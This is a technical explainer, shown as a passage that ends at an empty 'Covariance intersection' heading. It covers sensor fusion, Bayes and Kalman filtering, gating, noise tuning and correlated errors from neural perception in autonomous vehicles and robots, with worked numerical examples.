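# Sensor fusion and simultaneous localisation and mapping with learned perception in autonomous systems

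## What an autonomous system must estimate, and from what

Sensor fusion combines measurements from several sensors into one estimate of a physical situation, with a measure of how wrong that estimate may be. In the related problem of simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), a machine maps an unfamiliar place while working out its own position in it. Self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots depend on one or both. The probabilistic methods are decades old and rest on explicit assumptions about how sensors err. Neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training data, now do much of the processing between the raw signal and the estimate, and their errors often violate those assumptions.

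All these methods estimate the system's state. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define the state as a minimal set of variables that, together with future control inputs, determines how the system will evolve, whatever its earlier history. Designers choose how much to include. For a car in city traffic, position, orientation and velocity may be enough to describe the car itself, while the engineers of a racing car would add tyres and suspension. A car that must avoid other vehicles also needs their positions and speeds. The vehicle's world model is the resulting estimate of its surroundings and its own place in them, including the uncertainty in that estimate.

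### What the sensors measure

Each pixel in a camera records the brightness of light arriving from one direction during the exposure. In the simplest model, a point at sideways offset X and distance Z appears at f·X/Z from the image centre, where f is the focal length. Doubling both X and Z leaves the point at the same place in the image, so its position in a single image gives its direction but not its distance. Neural networks can infer distance from cues such as apparent size. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates the best of them as competitive with ranging sensors in ordinary conditions, but warns that in unfamiliar light their estimates can be confident and geometrically wrong. Cameras typically fail when low sun, darkness or fog causes a loss of contrast.

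Lidar sends out laser light and, in its most common form, times the echo. The distance is R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light and τ is the round-trip time, so a pulse returns from an object 50 m away after about 334 nanoseconds. Rain and fog absorb some of the pulse and scatter some of it back early, which removes distant objects from the data and adds false near ones. Radar works in much the same way with radio waves, but bad weather affects it far less. It also uses the shift in frequency to measure how fast an object is approaching or receding. Its angular resolution is coarse. A good production radar separates directions about 1° apart, which at 100 m is 1.75 m, or half the width of a typical lane. Radio waves that bounce off metal surfaces can also produce ghosts, which are echoes that seem to come from empty space.

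Satellite positioning (GNSS, of which GPS is one system) uses the travel times of signals from at least four satellites to solve for the receiver's three coordinates and its clock error. Under open sky, an ordinary receiver is accurate to 2–5 m, and correction services reduce the error to centimetres. Between tall buildings, a signal may reach the receiver only after reflecting off a wall, and the longer path adds metres or tens of metres to the measured distance. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* singles out these errors as hazardous because the affected signals still pass the receiver's normal checks on strength and geometry.

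An inertial measurement unit (IMU) contains accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure acceleration and rate of turn 100 to 1,000 times a second. Software adds up acceleration over time to get velocity, then adds up velocity to get position, so any error also accumulates, which engineers call drift. An accelerometer that reads a constant 0.01 m/s² too high produces a position error of ½·0.01·t² metres after t seconds, which is 0.5 m after 10 seconds and 18 m after a minute. Satellite positioning does not drift, but the reported position can jump and the signal can be lost, whereas an IMU needs no outside signal. Vehicles therefore commonly use the two together in cities, as *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception* (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes.

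### Belief, and the rule for updating it

Since every reading is imperfect, an estimator does better to keep a probability distribution over the possible states than a single guess. This distribution, given all measurements so far, is its belief. The usual choice is the Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, which two numbers describe completely. The mean μ is the centre. The variance σ² is the average squared distance from the centre, and its square root σ, the standard deviation, has the same unit as the quantity itself. In symbols:

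p(x) = exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²)

About 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two.

A state has several components, and their errors tend to move together. Suppose a car has travelled for a while on its wheel sensors alone. If its speed estimate is too high, its position estimate is probably too far forward. Covariance measures this link: it is the average product of the two errors, cov(X, Y) = E[(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])], where E stands for the average over the distribution. Say the position has a standard deviation of 1 m, the speed one of 0.5 m/s, and their covariance is 0.4. Anyone who then learns that the position estimate is 1 m too far forward can infer that the speed estimate is, on average, 0.4 m/s too high. The covariance matrix Σ collects the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere, and the Gaussian for a whole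 vector of unknowns becomes:

p(x) = exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)) / √det(2πΣ)

Its contours are ellipses, long in the directions where the state is uncertain.

A measurement model relates sensor readings to the state by describing what a sensor should read in a given state and how its errors are distributed. It is commonly written as z = h(x) + δ, where z is the reading, h(x) is the ideal reading in state x, and δ is random noise with mean zero and covariance R. The model can also be written as p(z | x), the probability of reading z if the state is x.

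With a second model for how the state changes under a control input u, the estimator can update its belief again and again. Gammelli and colleagues call the procedure the Bayes filter. It alternates between two steps:

predict: bel⁻(xₜ) = ∫ p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, uₜ) · bel(xₜ₋₁) dxₜ₋₁

correct: bel(xₜ) = η · p(zₜ | xₜ) · bel⁻(xₜ)

The prediction moves each possible previous state forward and adds up the results. The correction multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the likelihood of the new reading given that state. The constant η only rescales the total to one.

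In one of the textbook's examples, a robot is in room A with probability 3/4 and otherwise in room B. It takes a picture whose features would appear with probability 3/4 in room A and 1/2 in room B. The correction raises the probability of room A to (3/4 · 3/4) / (3/4 · 3/4 + 1/2 · 1/4) = 9/11, or 82%. The robot then drives for a few seconds, with one chance in ten of having changed rooms. The prediction lowers the probability of room A to 9/11 · 0.9 + 2/11 · 0.1, about 75%. Motion generally increases uncertainty about the robot's location, and informative measurements reduce it.

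The rule is exact if its assumptions hold. One is that the state is complete, so that the past adds nothing to a prediction made from the present. The other matters more for what follows: the errors of different readings must be independent given the state. Someone who knew the true state would then learn nothing about one reading's error from another's. Only under this condition may an estimator multiply the probabilities of several readings:

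p(x | z₁, …, zₘ) ∝ p(x) · p(z₁ | x) · … · p(zₘ | x)

If the robot stands still and treats ten practically identical pictures as independent readings, each picture multiplies the odds for room A by 1.5, and the robot's belief rises from 75% to 99.4%. The ten pictures hold no more information than one, so the belief should rise only to 82%. A neural network that mistakes a poster for a pedestrian creates a similar problem, because it will probably make the same mistake in the next frame.

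### From a camera frame to an action

A car is following another at 50 m, using a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The frame gets a time stamp at exposure and must keep it through all later processing, because at 30 m/s a timing error of 10 milliseconds misplaces objects by 0.3 m. A neural network, the detector, then finds the vehicle in the image and outputs a box around it, a class ("car") and a confidence score.

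The software must convert a detected box from pixels into a position on the road. If it assumes that cars are 1.8 m wide and the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a box 36 pixels wide implies a distance of 1,000 · 1.8 / 36 = 50 m. An error of two pixels in the width changes that distance to 47 or 53 m, whereas shifting the whole box sideways by two pixels moves the car by only 10 cm. The error model for the measurement therefore needs much more uncertainty along the line of sight than across it. Some networks output an estimate of this uncertainty with each detection.

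The estimator next decides which known object the measurement belongs to, a step called data association. For each object it already tracks, it predicts the camera measurement and calculates the difference between the actual and predicted values, called the innovation. If the innovation is too large for the stated uncertainty, the estimator rejects the pairing, a test known as gating. Otherwise, it uses the measurement to correct its belief about that object, usually with a Kalman filter, the version of the Bayes filter for Gaussian beliefs and linear models. Other software then forecasts where the other vehicles will go, the planner chooses a trajectory, and the controller turns it into steering and braking.

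These stages run concurrently at different rates. Gammelli and colleagues report that, on a small drone, object detection runs at about 30 cycles a second, three-dimensional mapping at 2, trajectory planning at 10 and flight control at 200. Each stage uses the latest output of the others, including any errors in it.

*A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* uses a hypothetical scenario to show how far a small fault can spread. The camera has turned by 1° relative to the lidar, and nobody has noticed. At 100 m the two sensors disagree by 1.75 m, so the software pairs a pedestrian in the image with the wrong lidar points. The tracker receives a measurement that appears consistent and outputs a small covariance. The forecast inherits that covariance, and the planner accepts a gap in traffic that it should have rejected. Each step follows from the software working as designed.

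In the pipeline above, only the detector is learned from data, but current systems learn more of the pipeline. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a learned encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs objects, semantic labels and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that carry information between networks in a form humans can't read. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a learned decoder that predicts the behaviour of other road users, produces maps and generates trajectories. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows the same layout. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* likens the vision-language part to what Tesla and the British company Wayve say about their own systems, and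 calls Waymo's system a hybrid because of its fusion encoder.

At Waymo, training data now shapes nearly every stage between sensor and trajectory. Two features of the older design remain: the network outputs explicit objects, which other software can check, and a separate onboard layer validates each trajectory before the car drives it. But Waymo gives no error model for those objects, and it uses "world model" to mean the trained network itself, whereas here the term means an explicit estimate with stated uncertainty.

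### Four kinds of error

The car at 50 m also shows why the kind of error matters as much as its size. Random noise, which filters are designed to reduce, is the jitter of the box edges from frame to frame. If this jitter causes a 3 m error in distance and is independent between frames, averaging n frames divides the error by √n, so a hundred frames reduce it to 0.3 m.

Unlike random error, a constant bias does not shrink as frames accumulate. Suppose the vehicle is a lorry 2.5 m wide. A box 36 pixels wide then corresponds to a distance of 69 m, but the software, which uses an assumed width of 1.8 m, computes 50 m in every frame. After a hundred frames, the stated error is 0.3 m and the real error is 19 m. The estimate is overconfident, and more data of the same sort makes it more so. The standard remedy is to add the bias to the state as another unknown for the filter to estimate. This needs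 a second source of information, such as a radar reading, because the camera alone cannot distinguish a wide vehicle far away from a narrow one nearby.

Gross errors, or outliers, are single readings unrelated to the quantity being measured, as when the detector draws its box around a reflection. Under a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 m, an error of 30 m is almost impossible, so a filter that assumes this distribution and accepts such a reading will shift its estimate much too far. Gating, which rejects readings far from the filter's prediction, removes most outliers, but it also removes correct readings when the estimate is wrong. This is a serious weakness in combination with bias.

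When data are missing, the estimator can only predict, and its uncertainty grows until the next measurement. This is fairly harmless for a short time, provided the software can tell a missing reading from an empty road. A camera blinded by the sun still delivers images, and the detector returns an empty list of objects, as it would for an empty road.

The US road safety regulator NHTSA is investigating possible failures of this kind in Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD, which relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, the system did not recognise the impaired visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle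 ahead or had never detected it. According to Tesla, a later update to the software that detects degraded cameras might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects under-reporting because Tesla's data did not allow a uniform search for such crashes. The agency moved the case to a more advanced stage in March 2026 and was still gathering evidence in July, according to its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), so the alleged defect remains unproven.

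Outside the laboratory, the four kinds overlap. Gammelli and colleagues point out that a moving robot keeps changing the conditions under which it measures, which makes random and systematic error harder to tell apart. Their example is a sonar whose timing noise is close to Gaussian until the sound meets a material that reflects it like a mirror. The readings are then too long, and a realistic error distribution would need two peaks.

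### Noise uncertainty and model uncertainty

A neural network's estimates have two kinds of uncertainty. Noise (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data. For example, a distant car covers few pixels, and more training cannot add any. A network can learn to output a variance for this uncertainty alongside each estimate. Model (epistemic) uncertainty is doubt about what the network has learned. It is large for objects unlike anything in the training data, and training on examples of such objects reduces it.

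One common way to measure model uncertainty is to train several networks separately and compare their estimates. Their position estimates might agree to within a metre for an ordinary saloon car but differ by tens of metres for an overturned lorry. The total variance is the average of the variances the networks predict plus the variance of their estimates. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks trained on the same data can have the same gaps.

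Noise in one frame may well be independent of noise in the next, in which case averaging over frames reduces it. But if a network was never trained on overturned lorries, its error on one is likely to persist from frame to frame for as long as the lorry is in view. Using a larger variance in the measurement model slows the growth of false confidence but does not make these errors independent.

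## The Kalman filter: updating an estimate and its uncertainty

When beliefs are Gaussian and models are linear, both steps of the Bayes filter can be computed by updating a mean and a covariance. Rudolf Kalman published the equations in 1960 in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*. Welch, a computer scientist who hosts a transcription of the paper, says the research and applications that followed were largely due to advances in digital computing, and highlights navigation as an area of use.

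### One unknown

A car is rolling towards the back of a queue, and the only unknown is the distance to the last vehicle. A moment ago the estimate was 12 m with a variance of 3 m². Since then the car should have come 2 m closer, with an error whose variance is 1 m². The prediction shifts the mean and adds the variances, because the error in the motion is independent of the error in the old estimate:

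μ⁻ = μ + u = 12 − 2 = 10

Σ⁻ = Σ + Q = 3 + 1 = 4

Here Σ is a single number, the variance. The expected change is u, and Q is the process noise, the variance that the motion adds.

The lidar now reads z = 12 m, and its errors have variance R = 1. The filter moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading:

μ = μ⁻ + K (z − μ⁻)

The bracket is the innovation, and the fraction K is the Kalman gain. Whatever the value of K, the remaining error is (1 − K) times the error of the prediction plus K times the error of the reading. If those two errors are independent, the variance of the result is:

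Σ = (1 − K)² Σ⁻ + K² R

The best K makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

K = Σ⁻ / (Σ⁻ + R), and with it Σ = (1 − K) Σ⁻

If the errors are correlated, the sum gains a cross term and this K no longer gives the minimum.

In the example, K = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The estimate becomes 10 + 0.8 · 2 = 11.6 m, and its variance falls to 0.2 · 4 = 0.8. A radar then reads 11 m with variance 4. This time the gain is 0.8 / 4.8, or one sixth, because the estimate has a much lower variance than the reading. The new estimate is 11.5 m with variance 0.667.

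Multiplying the bell curves, as in the Bayes filter, gives the same numbers. Their inverse variances add, which is an easier rule to remember.

1/Σ = 1/4 + 1/1 + 1/4 = 1.5, so Σ = 0.667

The mean is the average of the three values, weighted by their inverse variances: (10/4 + 12/1 + 11/4) / 1.5 = 11.5. The order of the readings does not affect the result. Engineers call the inverse variance "information". Even a poor sensor adds a little information, so a correction never raises the stated variance.

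### Several unknowns

For a state with several components, Gammelli and colleagues give the filter in matrix form. The prediction is:

μ⁻ = A μ + B u

Σ⁻ = A Σ Aᵀ + Q

The matrix A carries the old state forward by one time step, B converts the control input u into a change of state, and Q is now the covariance of the process noise. The correction is:

ν = z − C μ⁻

S = C Σ⁻ Cᵀ + R

K = Σ⁻ Cᵀ S⁻¹

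μ = μ⁻ + K ν

Σ = (I − K C) Σ⁻ (I − K C)ᵀ + K R Kᵀ

C converts a state into the reading it should produce, ν is the innovation, S is the innovation's predicted covariance, R is the sensor noise covariance, and I is the identity matrix. The last line, the Joseph form, is the matrix version of the formula with the two squares. With the optimal gain it equals the shorter (I − K C) Σ⁻, but it is less sensitive to rounding errors, which can produce negative variances in the shorter form.

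Off-diagonal covariances let a sensor correct quantities that it does not measure. Suppose the state is a position with variance 1 and a speed with variance 0.25, with no covariance between them, and ignore process noise. Over one second, an error in speed adds to the error in position, so the position variance rises to 1.25 and the covariance to 0.25. A position sensor with variance 1.25 then has S = 2.5 and gains of 0.5 for position and 0.1 for speed. If it measures the car 2 m further ahead than predicted, the filter raises the position by 1 m and the speed by 0.2 m/s. *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, from the open-source drone autopilot ArduPilot, explains that satellite positions can correct velocity, orientation angles and gyroscope bias in this way. PX4, another open-source autopilot, also includes gyroscope biases in its state, along with orientation, velocity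 and position.

The rule about inverse variances survives in the matrix case as the information form:

Σ⁻¹ = (Σ⁻)⁻¹ + Cᵀ R⁻¹ C

When the filter stores the inverse of the covariance, each sensor adds its own term, and a matrix of zeros represents total ignorance, which would otherwise require an infinite covariance. The drawback is that the prediction step is simple for covariances but awkward for their inverses.

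The Kalman filter has the smallest mean squared error of any estimator that uses the same readings, provided certain conditions hold. The matrices A, B and C must be correct, and the initial belief must be Gaussian. The noise must be Gaussian with mean zero and known covariances Q and R. It must also be independent across time steps, and process noise must be independent of sensor noise. If the Gaussian conditions fail but the others hold, the filter is still the best linear estimator. It may not be if the noise is biased or not independent, and the persistent errors of a neural detector violate both of these conditions.

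### When a reading disagrees

Suppose the lidar had read 30 m instead of 12, perhaps because the pulse missed the last vehicle and hit a wall behind it. The gain is still 0.8, so the estimate jumps to 10 + 0.8 · 20 = 26 m. The variance is also still 0.8. The formulas for Σ⁻, S, K and Σ don't include the reading z, and with fixed linear models an engineer could calculate all four before the drive begins. The filter therefore gives 26 m the same standard deviation, 0.9 m, as it gave 11.6 m.

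The innovation does contain evidence of the problem. Its expected variance is S = 4 + 1 = 5, and the normalised innovation squared (NIS) compares the two:

NIS = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

The normalised innovation squared (NIS) is 2² / 5 = 0.8 for the reading of 12 m and 20² / 5 = 80 for the reading of 30 m. In a correct filter with one measured quantity, the NIS averages 1 and is below 3.84 in 95% of cases.

A companion test uses the real error, x − μ, where x is the true state. The normalised estimation error squared (NEES) is:

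NEES = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

If the true distance is 11 m, the NEES is 0.6² / 0.8 = 0.45 after the good reading and 15² / 0.8 = 281 after the bad one. Computing the NEES requires a simulation or a much more accurate reference system, whereas any vehicle can compute the NIS on the road.

*Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) explains the expected values of the NIS and NEES using the chi-squared distribution. Dividing an error vector by the matrix square root of its covariance turns it into independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The sum of the squares of n such numbers follows the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, whose mean is n. For the NIS, n is the number of measured quantities, and for the NEES it is the number of state components.

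NEES values vary widely between runs, so engineers average over many runs and check whether the average is too high or too low, as *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) describes. With 50 independent runs and one unknown, the average NEES of a correct filter falls between about 0.65 and 1.43 in 95% of trials. A higher average means the filter is overconfident, and a lower one means it overestimates its uncertainty.

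### Gating

Gating can apply a precise threshold to the NIS. The table shows the effect of a threshold of 3.84 when the 11 m radar reading follows the lidar reading.

| Lidar reading | Treatment | Estimate after the radar reading | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | used | 11.5 m | 0.667 |
| 30 m | used | 23.5 m | 0.667 |
| 30 m | rejected by the gate | 10.5 m | 2 |

The larger variance in the last row is right because the filter has had only one useful reading. The middle row assumes that nothing checks the radar either. If only the radar had a gate, its correct reading would have an NIS of 15² / 4.8 = 47, and the filter would reject it and keep the false 26 m.

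Deployed systems use such gates routinely. ArduPilot's older EKF2 filter divides each sensor's squared innovation by the largest value it will accept. According to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, the filter rejects a sensor when this ratio exceeds 1, and the ratio for good sensors typically stays below 0.3 in flight. The open-source driving software Autoware gates the inputs to its localiser by their Mahalanobis distance, which is the square root of the NIS. Its entry in ROS Index, a directory of robot software, also lists compensation for late messages and automatic estimation of a heading bias caused by badly mounted sensors.

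Once the estimate is wrong, a gate can reject correct readings for a long time. Suppose a filter has started from a false echo and estimates 26 m with variance 0.8 m², while the true distance stays at 11 m. If the process noise adds 1 m² per step, the filter rejects 56 correct lidar readings in a row before its variance is large enough to accept one. At ten readings a second, that takes more than five seconds, and with a smaller Q it takes longer.

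The forum post *Analysis on FusionCore vs robot_localization* describes this problem in a comparison of a new gated filter, FusionCore, with an established package that ran without a gate. On a recording with a long period of poor satellite positioning, the ungated filter was more accurate. A fallback mode cut FusionCore's error by 53%, but it was still less accurate than the ungated filter, and the post leaves open how a gated filter should best recover. The result comes from one recording and one developer's settings, but the mechanism is general. Many designs therefore limit how long a gate may keep rejecting the same sensor before the filter resets.

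### Non-linear models

Few real sensors are linear. With the camera from the car-following example, the expected box width at distance Z is 1,800 / Z pixels, so the same change in width means a much larger change in distance for a far car than for a near one. The extended Kalman filter (EKF) handles such models with a straight-line approximation at the current estimate. For a predicted distance of 50 m with a standard deviation of 10 m, and a box-width error of 2 pixels, it works like this:

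1. Put the prediction through the exact model. The expected width is 1,800 / 50 = 36 pixels.
2. Calculate the slope of the model at that point, −1,800 / 50² = −0.72 pixels per metre. It takes the place of C. With several unknowns it becomes the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives.
3. Apply the ordinary correction. S is 0.72² · 100 + 4 = 55.8, and K is −0.72 · 100 / 55.8 = −1.29 metres per pixel.

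If the detected box is 45 pixels wide, the innovation is 9 pixels, and the filter gives an estimate of 38.4 m with a standard deviation of 2.7 m. A sensible estimate must lie between the predicted 50 m and the 40 m that corresponds to a width of 45 pixels. The filter overshot because the true curve is steeper at 40 m than at 50 m. The iterated version of the filter repeats the linearisation at each new estimate and reaches 40.3 m. The prediction step has the same weakness if the motion model is curved. Gammelli and colleagues warn that the EKF can become inconsistent or diverge when the model bends strongly within the range of uncertainty.

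The unscented Kalman filter (UKF) keeps the exact model and approximates the belief instead. It represents a Gaussian over n unknowns by 2n + 1 chosen states, called sigma points: the mean, plus a pair on opposite sides of it for each dimension. With a common choice of spread, the sigma points for the car are 50, 32.7 and 67.3 m, with weights 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The filter then takes these steps:

1. Put every point through the exact model, which gives widths of 36, 55.1 and 26.7 pixels.
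2. Take the weighted average, 37.6 pixels, as the expected reading. The EKF used 36.
3. Calculate from the same points how much the width varies, and how width and distance vary together. Dividing the second quantity by the first, after adding the sensor noise to it, gives the gain.
4. Correct the mean and the covariance with that gain.

The UKF gives an estimate of 42.1 m with a standard deviation of 3.5 m. This estimate is about as far from the best answer as the EKF's, but it errs in the plausible direction and has a larger standard deviation. The UKF computes the mean and covariance of a transformed Gaussian to second-order accuracy, compared with first-order for the EKF. It needs no derivatives, but it must evaluate the models 2n + 1 times per step.

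Angles need care in either filter. A predicted bearing of 179° and a measured bearing of −179° differ by only 2°, but plain subtraction gives 358°, and a filter that uses this value will wrongly make a large correction.

Both filters summarise the belief by one mean and one covariance. This works well for a car whose position is uncertain by a metre or two, but it cannot represent the belief that a robot is in one of three separate places.

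### Particle filters

A particle filter represents the belief by a large number of sample states, the particles, which lie densely where the probability is high. Each step has three parts:

1. Move every particle according to the motion model, with a random error drawn separately for each.
2. Give each particle a weight equal to p(z | x), the probability of the new reading if that particle were the true state.
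3. Draw a new set of particles from the old one, with replacement, in proportion to the weights.

Without resampling, a few particles would soon have nearly all the weight, and the computer would waste its time on the rest. Gammelli and colleagues report that around a thousand particles are enough to be useful in many applications.

When the state is a robot's position and orientation and the robot has a map, this method is called Monte Carlo localisation. For example, a robot might be in a corridor that forms a 30 m loop, with identical 1 m wide doors at 5, 10 and 22 m. The robot does not know where it is, so the particles start evenly spread. Its door detector fires with probability 0.9 at a door and 0.05 elsewhere. After one detection, two thirds of the particles are at the three doors, in equal groups. A single Gaussian fitted to those groups would have its mean at 12.3 m, where there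 is no door. The robot then drives 5 m and detects a door again. Only the group that was at the 5 m door is now at another door, the one at 10 m, and it now holds 77% of the particles.

Both models depend on the map. A particle inside a wall gets probability zero, and the expected lidar range depends on the nearest obstacle along each beam. The software usually multiplies the probabilities of all beams as if their errors were independent. Gammelli and colleagues concede that this is not exact, since neighbouring beams may hit the same object. A person standing in front of the lidar shortens dozens of ranges at once, which affects the belief in the same way as the robot's ten identical pictures. For this reason, practitioners often use only a fraction of the beams.

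Resampling can also eliminate every particle near the true state. If someone then carries the robot elsewhere (the kidnapped robot problem), no particle is left to gain weight at the new place. The usual remedy is to scatter a few random particles over the map at every step. A false reading causes the same trouble as in the Kalman filter. If all particles lie near 10 m and the lidar reads 30 m, every weight is tiny, but rescaling the weights to sum to one hides this. Monitoring the average weight before rescaling makes the problem visible.

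For small problems, a grid with one probability per cell can replace the particles. At a resolution of 1 m and 1°, a floor of 50 by 20 m needs 360,000 cells. The particle filter avoids regions where the robot is unlikely to be, but the number of particles it needs tends to rise steeply with the number of unknowns, so it suits a robot's pose on a floor plan better than the dozens of quantities in a drone's navigation filter. Gammelli and colleagues note that many systems use particles while the location is ambiguous, then switch to a Kalman filter for fast tracking once a single hypothesis remains.

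### Choosing the noise settings

The Kalman filter is optimal only if Q and R are correct, and engineers rarely know either. *Two novel costs for determining the tuning parameters of the Kalman Filter* (2011) notes that designers usually have to set them by ad hoc procedures. R is easier to estimate, because engineers can compare a sensor with a better instrument and measure the scatter. Q accounts for everything the motion model leaves out, such as braking, gusts of wind or wheel slip. Engineers commonly start from the largest acceleration the vehicle is likely to undergo, replay recorded drives through the filter and adjust Q until the average NIS matches its expected value. Successive innovations should also be uncorrelated, so if they keep the same sign for several seconds, the model is missing something.

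*Weak in the NEES?* automates the search for settings. It simulates many runs in which the true state is known, scores each pair of settings by how far the NEES or NIS lies from its expected value, and uses Bayesian optimisation to choose the next pair from the results so far. The paper also states that the covariance should not be very large, since a filter could avoid overconfidence by always reporting high uncertainty.

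Accuracy alone is a poor guide to these settings. The size of each correction depends on a ratio of assumed errors, as ArduPilot notes, so multiplying Σ, Q and R by four leaves every estimate unchanged but doubles every stated standard deviation. In the lidar example, if R is set to 0.25 when its true value is 1, the gain rises to 0.94. The real error variance is then 0.90, only slightly worse than the optimal 0.80, but the filter reports a variance of 0.24.

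Because of this danger, manufacturers tend to err toward larger covariances. Analog Devices' *Tuning the Extended Kalman Filter in the ADIS16480* explains that the default covariances in this motion sensor are larger than the theoretical values to cover errors that the model omits. The sensor also adjusts some of them during operation, according to the size of the innovations.

Inflating R can make the estimate less accurate. If the engineer sets R to 9 instead of 1, the gain drops to 0.31 and the filter discards most of the information in the lidar reading. The formula with the two squares then gives a real error variance of 0.69² · 4 + 0.31² · 1 = 2.0, against 0.8 with the correct R, so the typical error is 59% larger. The gate also widens. A reading of 17 m has an NIS of 9.8 with the correct R and fails the test, but with the inflated R its NIS is 3.77 and it passes.

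Too large a Q has the opposite effect of making the filter follow the noise in every reading. For a nearly constant quantity with a true process variance of 0.01 per step and R = 1, raising Q from 0.01 to 1 more than doubles the typical error, from 0.31 to 0.67.

Gating complicates this procedure. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) points out that nearly all innovation diagnostics in practice use only the readings that passed the gate. For one measured quantity and a threshold of 3.84, this lowers the average NIS of a perfectly tuned filter from 1 to 0.76. An engineer who expects 1 will conclude that R is too large and reduce it. The average also cannot reveal serious overconfidence. Even if the actual innovations are many times larger than S implies, the average NIS of those that pass the gate is at most 1.28, provided the innovations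 before gating are Gaussian and centred on zero. The share of rejected readings, which should be 5%, is a much better indicator.

Tuning cannot fix every filter error. Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel (2026), in *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals*, simulated a mobile-phone base station that tracks a drone by radio echoes. Their EKF estimated horizontal position and velocity and assumed a fixed height. The NIS averaged 0.55 where 3 was expected, which suggests that the filter's stated uncertainty was too large. The NEES averaged 23.29 where 4 was expected, which means that it was far too small. Both averages fall as R increases, so no value of R can raise the NIS and lower the NEES as required.

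One cause was a bias of about −8 m in the measured range, with a scatter of only 2.3 m around it. Because the readings were consistent, the estimate settled at the biased range and the innovations stayed small. The gate could not catch the bias, because its threshold was 16 and, with an assumed range error of 8 m, a bias of that size adds at most 1 to the NIS. Gurung and colleagues also blame the motion model and the fixed height, and advise against using this filter's covariance for gating or fusion. Adding a second transmitter changed the geometry so that height could be measured, and the tracker then estimated the drone's height as 55.3 m, when the true height was 55 m.

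## Combining sources that share errors

The drone tracker's range readings agreed with one another because they all contained nearly the same bias. Adding inverse variances in a filter is valid only if the readings' errors are uncorrelated. When the readings share an error, the filter counts the evidence they have in common once for every reading.

Suppose n readings of a distance each have standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, which is their covariance divided by σ². Each error then behaves like the sum of a part that all readings share, with variance ρσ², and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging divides the private variance by n and leaves the shared part unchanged:

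variance of the mean = σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With σ = 1 m, ρ = 0.5 and n = 10, the variance of the average is 0.55 m². A filter that assumes independent errors computes 0.1 m², although the ten readings provide less information than two independent ones. A thousand readings would lower the computed variance to 0.001 m², but the actual variance cannot fall below 0.5 m².

The innovations do not reveal the shared error, because it is in both the new reading and the estimate built from earlier readings, and it cancels when the filter subtracts one from the other. If the object stands still and the filter starts with no prior knowledge, the NIS averages 0.5 instead of 1, while the NEES averages 5.5 after ten readings. Tuning R by the NIS would therefore make the filter more overconfident.

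Double counting also reduces accuracy once another sensor contributes. Suppose an independent radar reading with variance 1 m² follows the ten readings. It should have a weight of 35%, but the filter gives it 9%. The actual error variance is then 0.46 m², compared with 0.35 m² under correct weights.

### Network errors over time

Successive video frames are nearly identical, so a detector's errors tend to carry over from one to the next. If the correlation between errors is multiplied by φ for each frame of separation, a long series of N frames reduces the error only as much as N(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent frames would. For φ = 0.9, that is N/19. In the car-following example, a hundred frames would reduce a 3 m error to 0.3 m if their errors were independent, but with φ = 0.9 they reduce it only to 1.2 m.

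Tracking research has mostly ignored noise that is correlated over time, according to *From Target Tracking to Targeting Track* (2025), and the methods that do handle it usually assume correlation only between adjacent time steps. A slowly drifting error can still show up as a run of innovations (differences between measurements and predictions) with the same sign, but an error that stays constant while the object is in view cancels out of them.

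Russell and Reale (2019), in *Multivariate Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, measured the effect of correlated errors in an early test on recorded drives. Their network estimated a car's motion from pairs of adjacent video frames and predicted a covariance for each estimate. In a standard Kalman filter, these learned covariances gave a larger position error than one fixed covariance, 0.162 m per frame pair against 0.147 m. In a second filter, which included the measurement error in its state, the learned covariances gave a smaller error than the fixed one, 0.129 m against 0.136 m. When Russell and Reale instead trained the covariances through the standard filter, the network learned to predict more uncertainty for strongly correlated measurements, and the error fell to 0.138 m.

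When a network estimates a walker's movement from an IMU, the same IMU readings also drive the filter's prediction, so an error in them can affect both the prediction and the "measurement" that should correct it. *TLIO* (2020) trained its network to be less sensitive to such errors, to protect the independence assumption. It also found that a network that saw a longer stretch of data made smaller errors, but they were more correlated over time because the stretches overlapped more.

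Gu and Zou (2026), in *Differentiable Filtering for Inertial Odometry*, use half-second stretches that hardly overlap and train the network's outputs on the position error that remains after the filter's update. Adjusting only the covariances cut the average error over one second from 0.102 to 0.085 m, but the average position error over a whole walk rose from 1.84 to 1.90 m. Adjusting the movement estimates as well lowered the whole-walk error to 1.70 m, though with 15 test walks this gain could be due to chance. A covariance for one measurement has no entry for its correlation with the next, so training can make up for that correlation only indirectly.

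### Covariance intersection

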